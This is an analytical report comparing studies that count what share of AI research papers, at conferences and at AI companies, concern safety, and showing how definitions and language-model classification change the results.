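The figure reached policy papers by another route. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They cited the CSET cluster study and the Research Almanac, which they had consulted on 12 February 2024, almost two months before Semafor's article. Acharya co-wrote both the cluster study and this paper.

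Bengio and colleagues did not explain how they got the range, but it roughly spans the results of the two sources, less than 1% and about 2%. The cluster study covered three kinds of technical work and excluded research on bias as a subject of its own, while ETO included bias, user training and some work on governance. Combining the two results into one range makes the uncertainty look like measurement error, although some of it comes from a disagreement about what counts as safety.

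The paper gives the 1–3% figure without stating either definition. The figure appears in an argument about large-scale risks, shortly before a discussion of autonomous systems escaping human control, so readers could easily take it as the share of research on preventing catastrophe. The broad figure partly fits the context, since Bengio and colleagues also call for research on robustness, interpretability and bias. They ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The 1–3% is a share of publications, so it does not show how far current spending falls short of that target.

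Neither source shows how much of the 1–3% is about catastrophic risk. The notable clusters of safety research that ETO highlighted included work on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and detecting inputs unlike the training data. In the current table, the ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, an engineering firm, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. If ETO's total is roughly right, research on safety in the narrow sense must be less than 2% of AI research, and perhaps far less.

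## How fast has safety research grown at the main AI conferences?

Two studies from 2026 counted safety papers year by year at the main AI conferences, where the total number of papers is easy to establish. Both used a language model to classify every accepted paper by its title and abstract, under a narrow definition of AI safety. Both found that safety's share of papers rose from less than 1% in 2020 to about 6% in 2025, with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. The rise looks solid, but its size relative to the 2020 share is much less certain.

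### How the two studies sort papers

The AI Safety Research Tracker is a public dataset and website, introduced in the post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026). It covers 55,794 papers from three large machine learning conferences: NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 2019 to 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, put each paper into one of four classes:

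- AI safety, which the Tracker limits to "frontier & misalignment", meaning the most capable models and systems that pursue unintended goals;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety papers. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains and scored how centrally the paper addressed safety.

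Silva and Oduro covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The ten are the Tracker's three conferences, a fourth general AI conference, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. They used later DeepSeek models than the Tracker and almost the same four classes. Their safety class covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.

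They sorted the papers in two stages. The first was a simple screen in which a model kept any paper it was unsure about, because the second stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but could not recover one that had been dropped. This left 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers. In the second stage, a model with longer instructions judged whether safety or ethics was a side note in each paper, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Removing the papers that treated it as a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The second stage could not move a paper from one class to the other, even when the model recorded that the first stage had chosen the wrong class.

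The two studies are only partly independent, so their similar results suggest mainly that the count is repeatable. About three-fifths of the papers in Silva and Oduro's study come from the Tracker's three conferences, and their 19 subdomains include all 17 of the Tracker's.

### The rise in safety's share

| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
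|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (partial) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

In the Tracker's data, the share of accepted papers about safety rose 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. That multiple is sensitive to small errors because the model found only nine safety papers in 2019. If it had found 18, the rise would have been about 12-fold. The increase since 2023 is much less sensitive because it starts from 101 papers, and the share still rose more than fivefold in those three years.

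The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS doesn't take place until 6–12 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Adding NeurIPS will raise the number of safety papers but may not change the share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares so far.

ETO's estimate of 2–3% is well below 6% or 8%, even though it uses a broader definition. Much of the difference comes from the choice of years. Over 2019–2024, the period of ETO's latest edition, safety papers make up 1.9% of the Tracker's corpus and roughly 2.8% of ETO's.

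*Brainrot* (2026) reports, from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, about 600 AI safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. These were about 9% and 12% of all papers, so the share rose by only about a third, whereas it rose sixfold in the Tracker's data over the same years.

Silva and Oduro found that ethics research also grew, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, though its share stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by 69 papers. At the seven conferences not devoted to ethics, the lead was 419 papers, with 1,255 on safety and 836 on ethics.

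Silva and Oduro note that ethics "fell to 4.2%" of papers at those seven conferences in 2025. But their totals imply that it averaged 4.1% over the previous five years, so the fall must have been from a temporary peak. This is evidence against the complaint that safety has crowded out research on present harms, at least at these conferences, though ethics might have grown faster if safety had not boomed.

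### How much depends on the sorting

The Tracker's creators revised their instructions to the model until they thought the classification was fair. They published the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check individual decisions, but the post doesn't report any test of the labels against human judgement.

Silva and Oduro tested their screen and confirmation step by giving samples of papers to a second language model, Gemma 4. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether the screen should keep or drop a paper (kappa 0.89). Kappa was much lower for the confirmation step, at 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61), partly because of the lopsided labels described earlier.

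One of the two researchers then reviewed the papers on which the models disagreed. The reviewer agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases on the confirmation step and in only 12 of 30 on the screen. In the other 18, the study's model had kept a paper that the reviewer would have dropped. A lenient screen produces such errors, and the second stage is meant to correct them. But the review covered a small sample and involved only one person, so it does not make up for the low kappa.

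The weakness of the confirmation step matters because the step has a large effect on the growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers passing the screen was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the confirmed share in every year. They take this steady gap as evidence that the lenient screen did not create the trend. This is a good argument for the rise in percentage points, but even a constant gap changes how many times the share multiplied. Adding 1.5 points to the starting and ending shares turns a 13-fold increase, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold increase, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

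The scope rules may also have added to the growth. Silva and Oduro count an attack that fools a narrow image-recognition model as reliability research, but an attack on a large language model as safety research. A researcher who studied the first in 2020 and the second in 2025 would therefore be counted as moving into safety research, even if the aim of the work had barely changed. Machine learning has shifted towards language models since 2020, so this rule would have raised safety's share even without new interest in catastrophic risk.

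### Who writes the new papers?

The Tracker also looked for ties between safety papers and organisations that specialise in or fund AI safety. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to check each match. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a tie.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had an author from a tracked organisation. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or 16%. The post concludes that researchers outside these organisations account for most of the field's growth.

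Nine papers are too few to support a trend, since each one accounts for 11 percentage points. A better baseline is 2019 to 2025 combined, when about 450 of roughly 1,350 papers, or a third, had a tie. The share in 2026 was about half that, so the decline does not depend on the 2019 figure.

The method could still exaggerate the decline, because a list that is slow to add new organisations would miss more affiliations in recent years. The Tracker estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, but doesn't break this down by year.

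Which organisations have the most papers depends on how one assigns credit. If only the lead organisation is counted, the top three are MATS (a research training programme, 48 papers), Mila (a Canadian institute, 46) and Google DeepMind (42). If any affiliation is counted, the top three are the AI companies Google DeepMind (107), OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51). Open Philanthropy is the most common philanthropic funder in the acknowledgements, with 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10.

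If newcomers are writing most of the papers, they may also have different reasons for doing so. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post by a former trader who had recently entered the field, claims that most safety papers come from people pursuing academic careers rather than trying to make catastrophe less likely. This is an impression from building a database of papers, and the post doesn't measure motives. Motives can't be inferred from affiliations either, because a university researcher without a tracked funder may care about catastrophic risk as much as anyone at MATS.

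### What the papers are about

Both studies assign each safety paper to one main subdomain. The largest are interpretability, alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults).

| Main subdomain | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
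| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness tests | no such category | 91 (4%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
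| All others | 166 (7%) | 118 (5%) |

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Control means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its users.

The studies differ on the shares of papers about red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which both involve attacks on models. Together, the two subdomains make up 25% of the papers in each study, so the models that classified the papers seem to have found a similar amount of this research but divided it differently between the two.

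The two sources also differ on the early years. According to the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro instead found that interpretability and related work on understanding models made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 and 33% in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of papers on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems, shrank to under 1%. The sources may differ partly because Silva and Oduro put attacks on image models under reliability. The early samples are also very small, with only 19 papers making up the 56% in 2020.

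In Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together account for only 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro conclude that peer-reviewed safety research contains almost no work on the catastrophic risks the field cites when making its case to the public.

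The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. Each paper counts under one main subdomain, so a paper on using interpretability to detect deception may count only as interpretability. Researchers may also work on alignment training and scalable oversight to prevent loss of control, even when their abstracts don't mention catastrophe. The 28 papers do show that few researchers at these conferences made the four topics most openly about catastrophe their main subject.

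On the other hand, some of the 2,182 papers may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro count interpretability research as safety when it gives general insight into how models work, even if it studies only toy models. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers describe no harm.

### Does safety research leave out racial harm?

Silva and Oduro designed their study to test an argument about whose suffering counts as a safety problem. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, AI safety inherits this outlook when it treats loss of control as a catastrophe but anti-Black racism as bias, to be handled by a separate field. They state three expectations and the results that would contradict each one.

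They expected research on racial harm to appear outside the conferences that publish safety research. Of the 254 papers they identified as focused on race, 139 (55%) came from the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of the corpus. The four machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 30 of the 254.

Second, they expected safety researchers to rely on measurements of models and seldom on evidence from people. Among safety papers, 94% use automated metrics, about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. Among papers that name Black communities, 21% draw on participants and 14% on audits.

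The third examined how researchers describe racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and 6 of those mention it only as a dataset attribute. None mentions Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 have abstracts that describe the racial harm in safety terms.

Silva and Oduro find that race research counts as ethics, but they warn that this result is "partly true by construction". Their rules put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper studies it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They therefore add three measures that they consider independent of the class labels: how often safety papers mention race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear.

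The first of these is not really independent. If the rules put a study of racial bias in the ethics class, it cannot be among the safety papers that mention race, so the count of 8 papers partly reflects the same rule. The vocabulary measure avoids this problem but may have a similar one. "Bias" and "fairness" are among the most common harm terms in ethics abstracts, so a model that treats them as ethics vocabulary will label most descriptions of racial harm as ethics. The place of publication is the most independent of the three, although conferences on fairness can be expected to attract papers about racial discrimination.

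Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap also comes from how Silva and Oduro counted such harm. They did not include catastrophic risk unless the abstract gave more detail, so a paper on preventing human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no harm to people.

Some individual papers support the argument better than these totals. Researchers have found that filters for toxic language, and one form of alignment training, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of the safety field's methods, but the papers describe them as ethics problems. This fits the claim that the boundary between the fields does not depend on how severe a harm is or what causes it.

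The data give less support to the idea that safety has displaced research on race. The number of race-focused papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.24% to 0.34%, though research on safety grew far faster. Silva and Oduro coded race only in the safety and ethics classes, so they may have missed race-focused papers in the other two classes.

### What conference proceedings leave out

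A count of conference papers includes only accepted submissions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that much safety work appears instead in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. It suggests reading the Tracker as a record of how safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the whole field.

Researchers often present early or specialised work at workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for this year's meeting, on all subjects, from 454 valid proposals. Counts of the main programme exclude workshop papers, so a new topic could be active in workshops for some time before it appears in either study.

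Silva and Oduro also left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers publish new tests of AI systems. This may help explain why they found only 11 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities. The Tracker may omit these tracks too, since its paper totals for NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML match theirs exactly in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

AI companies also test their models for dangerous capabilities and often publish the results in their own reports, which neither study covers unless a version also appears at a conference. The low counts for control, deception and biological risk therefore show only that little such research reaches the main programme of these conferences, not that it is rare.

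Counting work outside conferences brings other problems. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, which Claude, Anthropic's language model, found by looking for safety papers and existing lists of them. It then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of the 8,000 as safety papers and read them. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers.

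This method can find preprints that never reached a conference, but it is more likely to find research linked to the original 350 papers. The author says it under-represents blog posts and anything not on arXiv, and probably misses papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular. When a reader asked about Distill, an online journal known for work on interpretability, the author found nothing from it in the database. A yearly count from this database would overstate growth if the database missed a larger share of early papers than of later ones.

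## How much does the count depend on the definition of safety?

Two research teams that sorted the same papers often disagreed about which ones were about safety. Of 1,882 papers that one team classified as safety, the other put only 514, or 27%, in the same class. They agreed far more often about ethics. The definition affects measured growth even more than the number of papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers at largely the same conferences rose about fourfold by one definition and 38-fold by another.

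### A broad definition applied in two steps

The broader sorting comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of whether safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their corpus is larger than Silva and Oduro's partly because it includes workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials. It lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML because the indexes they used did not yet cover them.

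They first wrote a list of 114 safety keywords and another of 102 ethics keywords, drawing on surveys of each field. The safety list includes terms from the narrow sense, such as "existential risk", "self-replication" and "shutdown problem", but also "distributional shift", "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which are common in ordinary machine learning. They then kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword.

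Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers, with a false positive rate of 41.3%. The ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers, with a false positive rate of 56%.

The test probably overstated recall, because its safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The false positive rates seem too high for the full corpus. A paper wrongly matched by the safety list must be either an ethics paper or an unrelated one. But the two lists together kept less than 12% of the corpus, and less than 10% of the papers in the final selection matched terms from both lists. A false positive rate of 41% does not fit either figure, so the matching may have worked differently in the test than in the full run.

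In the second step, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash used each remaining paper's title and abstract to classify whether its main contribution was to safety or ethics. The prompt defined safety as the "technical challenges of ensuring advanced AI systems are robust, reliable, and behave as intended", with value alignment, robustness, interpretability and avoiding catastrophic risks as examples. A method for making language models produce less harmful content would count as safety, but protection against traditional cybersecurity threats would not. This step left 6,442 papers.

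Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with it 91% and 94% of the time. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, "(111 examples)". Since 111 out of 120 is exactly 92.5%, the reported figure is probably the percentage of decisions on which the two people agreed, without kappa's correction for chance.

Roytburg and Miller introduce safety research in the narrow sense, as centred on "scaled intelligence, deceptive or scheming behaviors, and existential risk". The definition in their prompt is much broader, so they count the field in something close to the broad sense. This fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's distinction between the concept people think they are applying and the one they actually apply.

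### The same papers sorted twice

Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition of safety and put ordinary reliability research in a separate category. To compare their classification with Roytburg and Miller's, they matched papers by title, conference and year. They found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller had selected from conferences that both studies covered. The paper counts below are calculated from the percentages Silva and Oduro report.

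| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Silva and Oduro: safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 514 (27.3%) | 583 (31.0%) | 604 (32.1%) | 181 (9.6%) |
| Explainability | 344 | 66 (19.2%) | 153 (44.5%) | 62 (18.0%) | 63 (18.3%) |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 98 (4.7%) | 94 (4.5%) | 201 (9.6%) | 1,696 (81.1%) |

The 583 papers in the reliability class reflect a real difference in how safety is defined. For example, the study of a hospital program that misreads scans from a new machine deals with distributional shift, which is on Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms and is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Silva and Oduro would call the study reliability research because the program is a narrow image model. They acknowledge that older safety agendas include such work, but they did not want to count general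 improvements in reliability as progress on safety.

The 604 papers in general machine learning are harder to explain. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give "conservative" reinforcement learning as an example. These methods often learn from recorded data and avoid overrating actions that are rare in that data. The caution improves performance, whether or not a mistake would hurt anyone.

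If that description fits most of the 604, they are not safety papers in the broad sense either, and almost a third of the papers Roytburg and Miller count as safety are misclassified. That is hard to reconcile with their own check, in which people agreed with the model more than 90% of the time. The people may have applied the definition as broadly as the model did, since almost any improvement to a system helps it "behave as intended". Reading a sample of the 604 by hand would show how many are errors, but neither study reports doing this.

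Silva and Oduro give no examples of the 181 papers they put in ethics, but their rules suggest some. They usually count work on social bias in language models as ethics, such as a method that stops a chatbot from repeating racial stereotypes. That method closely resembles the example of safety research in Roytburg and Miller's prompt. Silva and Oduro also count methods for training models without exposing private data as ethics.

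The comparison probably understates the disagreement. It uses the classes from Silva and Oduro's lenient first screen, and only 69% of the papers it labelled as safety passed their second stage. If the same proportion of the 514 passed, the two studies would agree on about 350 of the 1,882 papers, or 19%.

The results for ethics are very different, with agreement on 1,696 of 2,091 papers. Some of the disagreements probably come from specific rules. For example, Silva and Oduro count attacks that extract private data from a large language model as safety research, while Roytburg and Miller list data privacy under ethics.

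The two studies agree less about which papers concern safety than about which concern ethics, even after correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa. When their labels are reduced to "safety" or "not safety", they agree on 65% of the matched papers and kappa is only 0.22. For "ethics" or "not ethics", they agree on 85% and kappa is 0.70. Both kappas would probably be higher across all the conference papers, because the matched set leaves out the many papers that both studies would easily reject.

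Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition can add the reliability class to safety. Doing this and also counting Roytburg and Miller's explainability papers as safety raises kappa from 0.22 to 0.49. Differences in scope therefore explain much, but not all, of the disagreement.

Random mistakes by the models are unlikely to explain the rest. When Silva and Oduro gave a second model the same instructions, its labels across the four classes matched the first model's 95% of the time (kappa 0.85). Each set of instructions seems to produce fairly repeatable labels, but the two sets pick out different papers.

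Agreement also varied by conference. It was 96.6% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, but 37.3% at NeurIPS. Which papers count as safety research is therefore least clear at the general machine learning conferences, which publish most of the safety research in Silva and Oduro's count.

### What does the co-authorship result still show?

The main finding of *Mind the Gap!* is that safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their selection, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors from the same camp. Judging from the rates they report for each camp, about 51% would have if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

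The authors' labels in this network come from keywords, not the language model's judgement. A paper is "pure safety" if all the keywords it matches are on the safety list, "pure ethics" if all are on the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. An author's label combines the scores of all their papers. So a researcher who writes only about explainable image recognition can count as "pure safety" without having written about advanced AI or catastrophic harm.

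By this method, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, are mixed. It is unclear how the main result counts them. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their camp. These rates combine to exactly the overall rate of 83.1% if the network contains only two camps, because a link between camps lowers both camps' rates but counts only once in the total. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields.

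The method may also make co-authors look more alike than they are, because a joint paper's keywords count towards each co-author's label. For an author with only two papers, one shared paper can be half the record. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random. This test shows that the pattern is not due to chance, but it cannot show how much of the pattern comes from shared papers, because shuffling also removes the effect of co-authorship.

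Other measures in the study show a milder separation. Five steps or fewer through the network connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so ethics researchers are slightly easier to reach from the safety camp than from their own. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. The figure is still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network rather than the division between safety and ethics.

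The result about ethics is easier to interpret than the result about safety, because the two studies largely agree on which papers are about ethics. The ethics result suggests that researchers on fairness, privacy and similar subjects form a recognisable group who mostly write with one another. The safety group mixes people working on robustness, explainability, alignment and other technical topics, so its distance from ethics researchers doesn't show that people worried about catastrophe avoid people worried about discrimination.

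Repeating the analysis with Silva and Oduro's classes would test that claim more directly. If narrow safety researchers were further from ethics researchers than reliability researchers were, this would be evidence of a divide over catastrophic risk. If both groups were equally distant from ethics researchers, the divide would more likely be the ordinary one between technical and social research.

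### A third way to draw the line

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts papers on "security and safety", one of four topics that it tracks within responsible AI. The others are fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, and transparency and explainability. The count covers six conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and two on ethics), all of which are also in Silva and Oduro's corpus.

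Stanford HAI searched for papers using a list of keywords for each topic. People then checked the papers found with the most ambiguous terms, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest. A paper can count under more than one topic. Stanford HAI's report gives no error rates for these checks.

The security list has 15 terms, including "safety", "red teaming", "adversarial attack", "cybersecurity", "fraud detection" and "forensic analysis". Some of these terms describe uses of AI against problems that would exist without it, which ETO's definition excludes. The list does not contain "alignment", and Stanford HAI puts "interpretability" under transparency. A paper on training a model to follow human values is included only if it also uses a word such as "safety" or "attacks". More than half of Silva and Oduro's safety papers are about interpretability or alignment training.

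The category is therefore broader than the narrow sense in some ways and narrower in others. It grew from 168 papers in 2020 to 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025, when it was the largest of the four topics. Stanford HAI also calls it the fastest growing. It added the most papers, but privacy grew by a larger percentage in 2025 (33%, compared with 23%).

### Why a broad definition shows slower growth

ETO's broad count rose about fourfold between 2017 and 2022, an average of about 33% a year. Silva and Oduro's narrow count rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, an average of about 107% a year.

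Some of this difference comes from the years covered. Silva and Oduro's period includes the surge after 2023, when the number of safety papers rose eightfold in two years. But their count had already risen 4.7-fold from 2020 to 2023, or about 68% a year. The corpora also differ. ETO covers journals, preprints and conferences of every kind, many of which may have taken up new topics more slowly than the leading conferences.

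Stanford HAI's count allows a fairer comparison, because it covers leading conferences and has figures for the same years as the two narrow counts. Its shares below are its counts divided by Silva and Oduro's totals of accepted papers at the six conferences.

| | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Growth | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, six conferences | 168 | 641 | 3.8-fold | 3.1% | 4.0% |
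| AI Safety Research Tracker, three conferences | 26 | 744 | 29-fold | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Silva and Oduro, ten conferences | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold | 0.5% | 6.4% |

Stanford HAI's six conferences include all three of the Tracker's. In 2020, Stanford HAI found over six times as many papers as the Tracker did. By 2025 it found fewer than the Tracker, although it still searched more conferences. At least 103 of the Tracker's safety papers in 2025 must therefore be missing from Stanford HAI's "security and safety" category.

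The starting size explains much of the difference in growth. A broad category combines several topics, and its growth is the average of their growth rates, weighted by their size at the start:

growth of the whole = (starting share of topic A × growth of A) + (starting share of topic B × growth of B) + …

Suppose a broad definition covers Silva and Oduro's 34 narrow papers from 2020 and another 400 on robustness and explainability. If those 400 grow only as fast as the conferences, which grew 2.9-fold, they become 1,160 papers by 2025, and the broad total rises from 434 to 2,442, or 5.6-fold. The narrow papers still increase 38-fold, but they have little effect on the overall growth rate because they made up only 8% of the total in 2020.

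The difference in starting size cannot explain the whole gap in the real data. Silva and Oduro's count gained 1,248 papers between 2020 and 2025. If it had started at 168 papers, like Stanford HAI's, the same gain would have been an 8.4-fold rise, more than twice Stanford HAI's 3.8-fold rise. The four extra conferences, three of them on language processing, explain part of the remaining difference. Alignment and interpretability papers that Stanford HAI's security list missed probably explain another part.

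Silva and Oduro's scope rule, described earlier, also makes their count rise when researchers switch from attacking image models to attacking chatbots. Stanford HAI's count stays the same, because its list includes "adversarial attack" whatever the target.

Like ETO's classifier, Stanford HAI's list may also miss growth in papers that use newer terms. It does not include "jailbreak", a common word in recent safety abstracts for a way round a model's safeguards, although some papers that use the word will match another term, such as "attacks". The 3.8-fold rise may therefore understate growth even in the broader topic that the category is meant to cover.

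The 38-fold rise is therefore good evidence that research on the safety of highly capable models, as Silva and Oduro define it, went from rare to common at these conferences. It is much weaker evidence about safety research in the broad sense, which already had a substantial literature in 2020.

### The main counts side by side

The table lists the main attempts to count safety research, with each study's definition. The shares for Azmi and colleagues, Roytburg and Miller, and Stanford HAI are calculated from published totals.

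| Study | What counts as safety | Corpus | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | The phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Scopus | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 | about 0.01% |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, first review | A clear need for safe AI in the stated motivation | Web of Science and Scopus | To November 2023 | 383 | – |
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability and reward learning | Clusters of AI papers | Published 2022 | 15,197 | 0.8% |
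| ETO, 2024 edition | Broad, including bias and explainability | AI articles of all kinds | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2.5% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Broad, by keywords and a language model | 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Stanford HAI | Security and safety keywords | 6 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,106 | 3.9% |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow | 10 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
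| AI Safety Research Tracker | Narrow | 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| *Brainrot* | Keywords in titles and abstracts | 3 conferences and those of the Association for Computational Linguistics | 2025 | over 2,000 | about 12% |

Roytburg and Miller's total covers only papers whose keywords all came from the safety list. Adding the 609 mixed papers would raise it to 3,483, or 3.4%.

The three studies of 2020–2025 found similar shares of safety papers, between 2.8% and 3.9%, but this doesn't show that they agree on which papers are about safety. Silva and Oduro disagree with Roytburg and Miller about most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety. The two studies' overall shares are similar partly because Roytburg and Miller's corpus includes tens of thousands of extra papers, which lower the share, and lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

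## What do AI companies publish and say under the name of safety?

The safety research that AI companies publish is mostly about training, testing and understanding models, with much less on what happens once people use them. In their public documents, the companies discuss a wider range of dangers, from biased answers to biological weapons. But companies decide which research to release and what to call it, so neither source gives a complete account of their work.

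### Two counts of company research

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a definition close to the narrow sense. They looked for technical research on "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They searched the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by hand, and used a program to search arXiv for papers with relevant terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. They kept 80 papers, published between January 2022 and July 2024.

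Delaney and colleagues sorted the papers into 11 categories. The largest, with 31 papers (39%), was on better ways to use human feedback in training. The next largest were interpretability (19 papers), robustness (10) and safety evaluations (9). The other 11 papers, including three on power-seeking by AI systems, were spread across five smaller categories. They found no papers on controlling untrusted models or on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

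Human feedback seems to make up a larger share of the companies' safety research than of conference research. The category covers roughly what Silva and Oduro called "alignment training" and "scalable oversight", which together made up 23% of the safety papers they classified. Companies have a commercial reason to favour this work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more useful.

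The list is somewhat rough. A coding error left some relevant papers out of the first version. The corrected version still has the figure "12 out of the 17" for Anthropic's share of interpretability papers, although the total is now 19. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that links to the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that the data looked fairly noisy in the field he knew.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition. It started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. A search for 23 keywords, including "bias", "privacy" and "testing", narrowed these by about half, and a language model then selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from the rest. The companies published 383 of these, or 15% of their generative AI papers, and the universities published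 795, or 12% of theirs.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, plus Meta and Microsoft |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| What counts | Technical work on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents | Technical and policy work on making AI safer or more reliable, before or after release |
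| Company papers | 80 | 383 |
| Categories | 11 | 8 |
| Main areas of company research | Human feedback, interpretability | Alignment, testing and evaluation |

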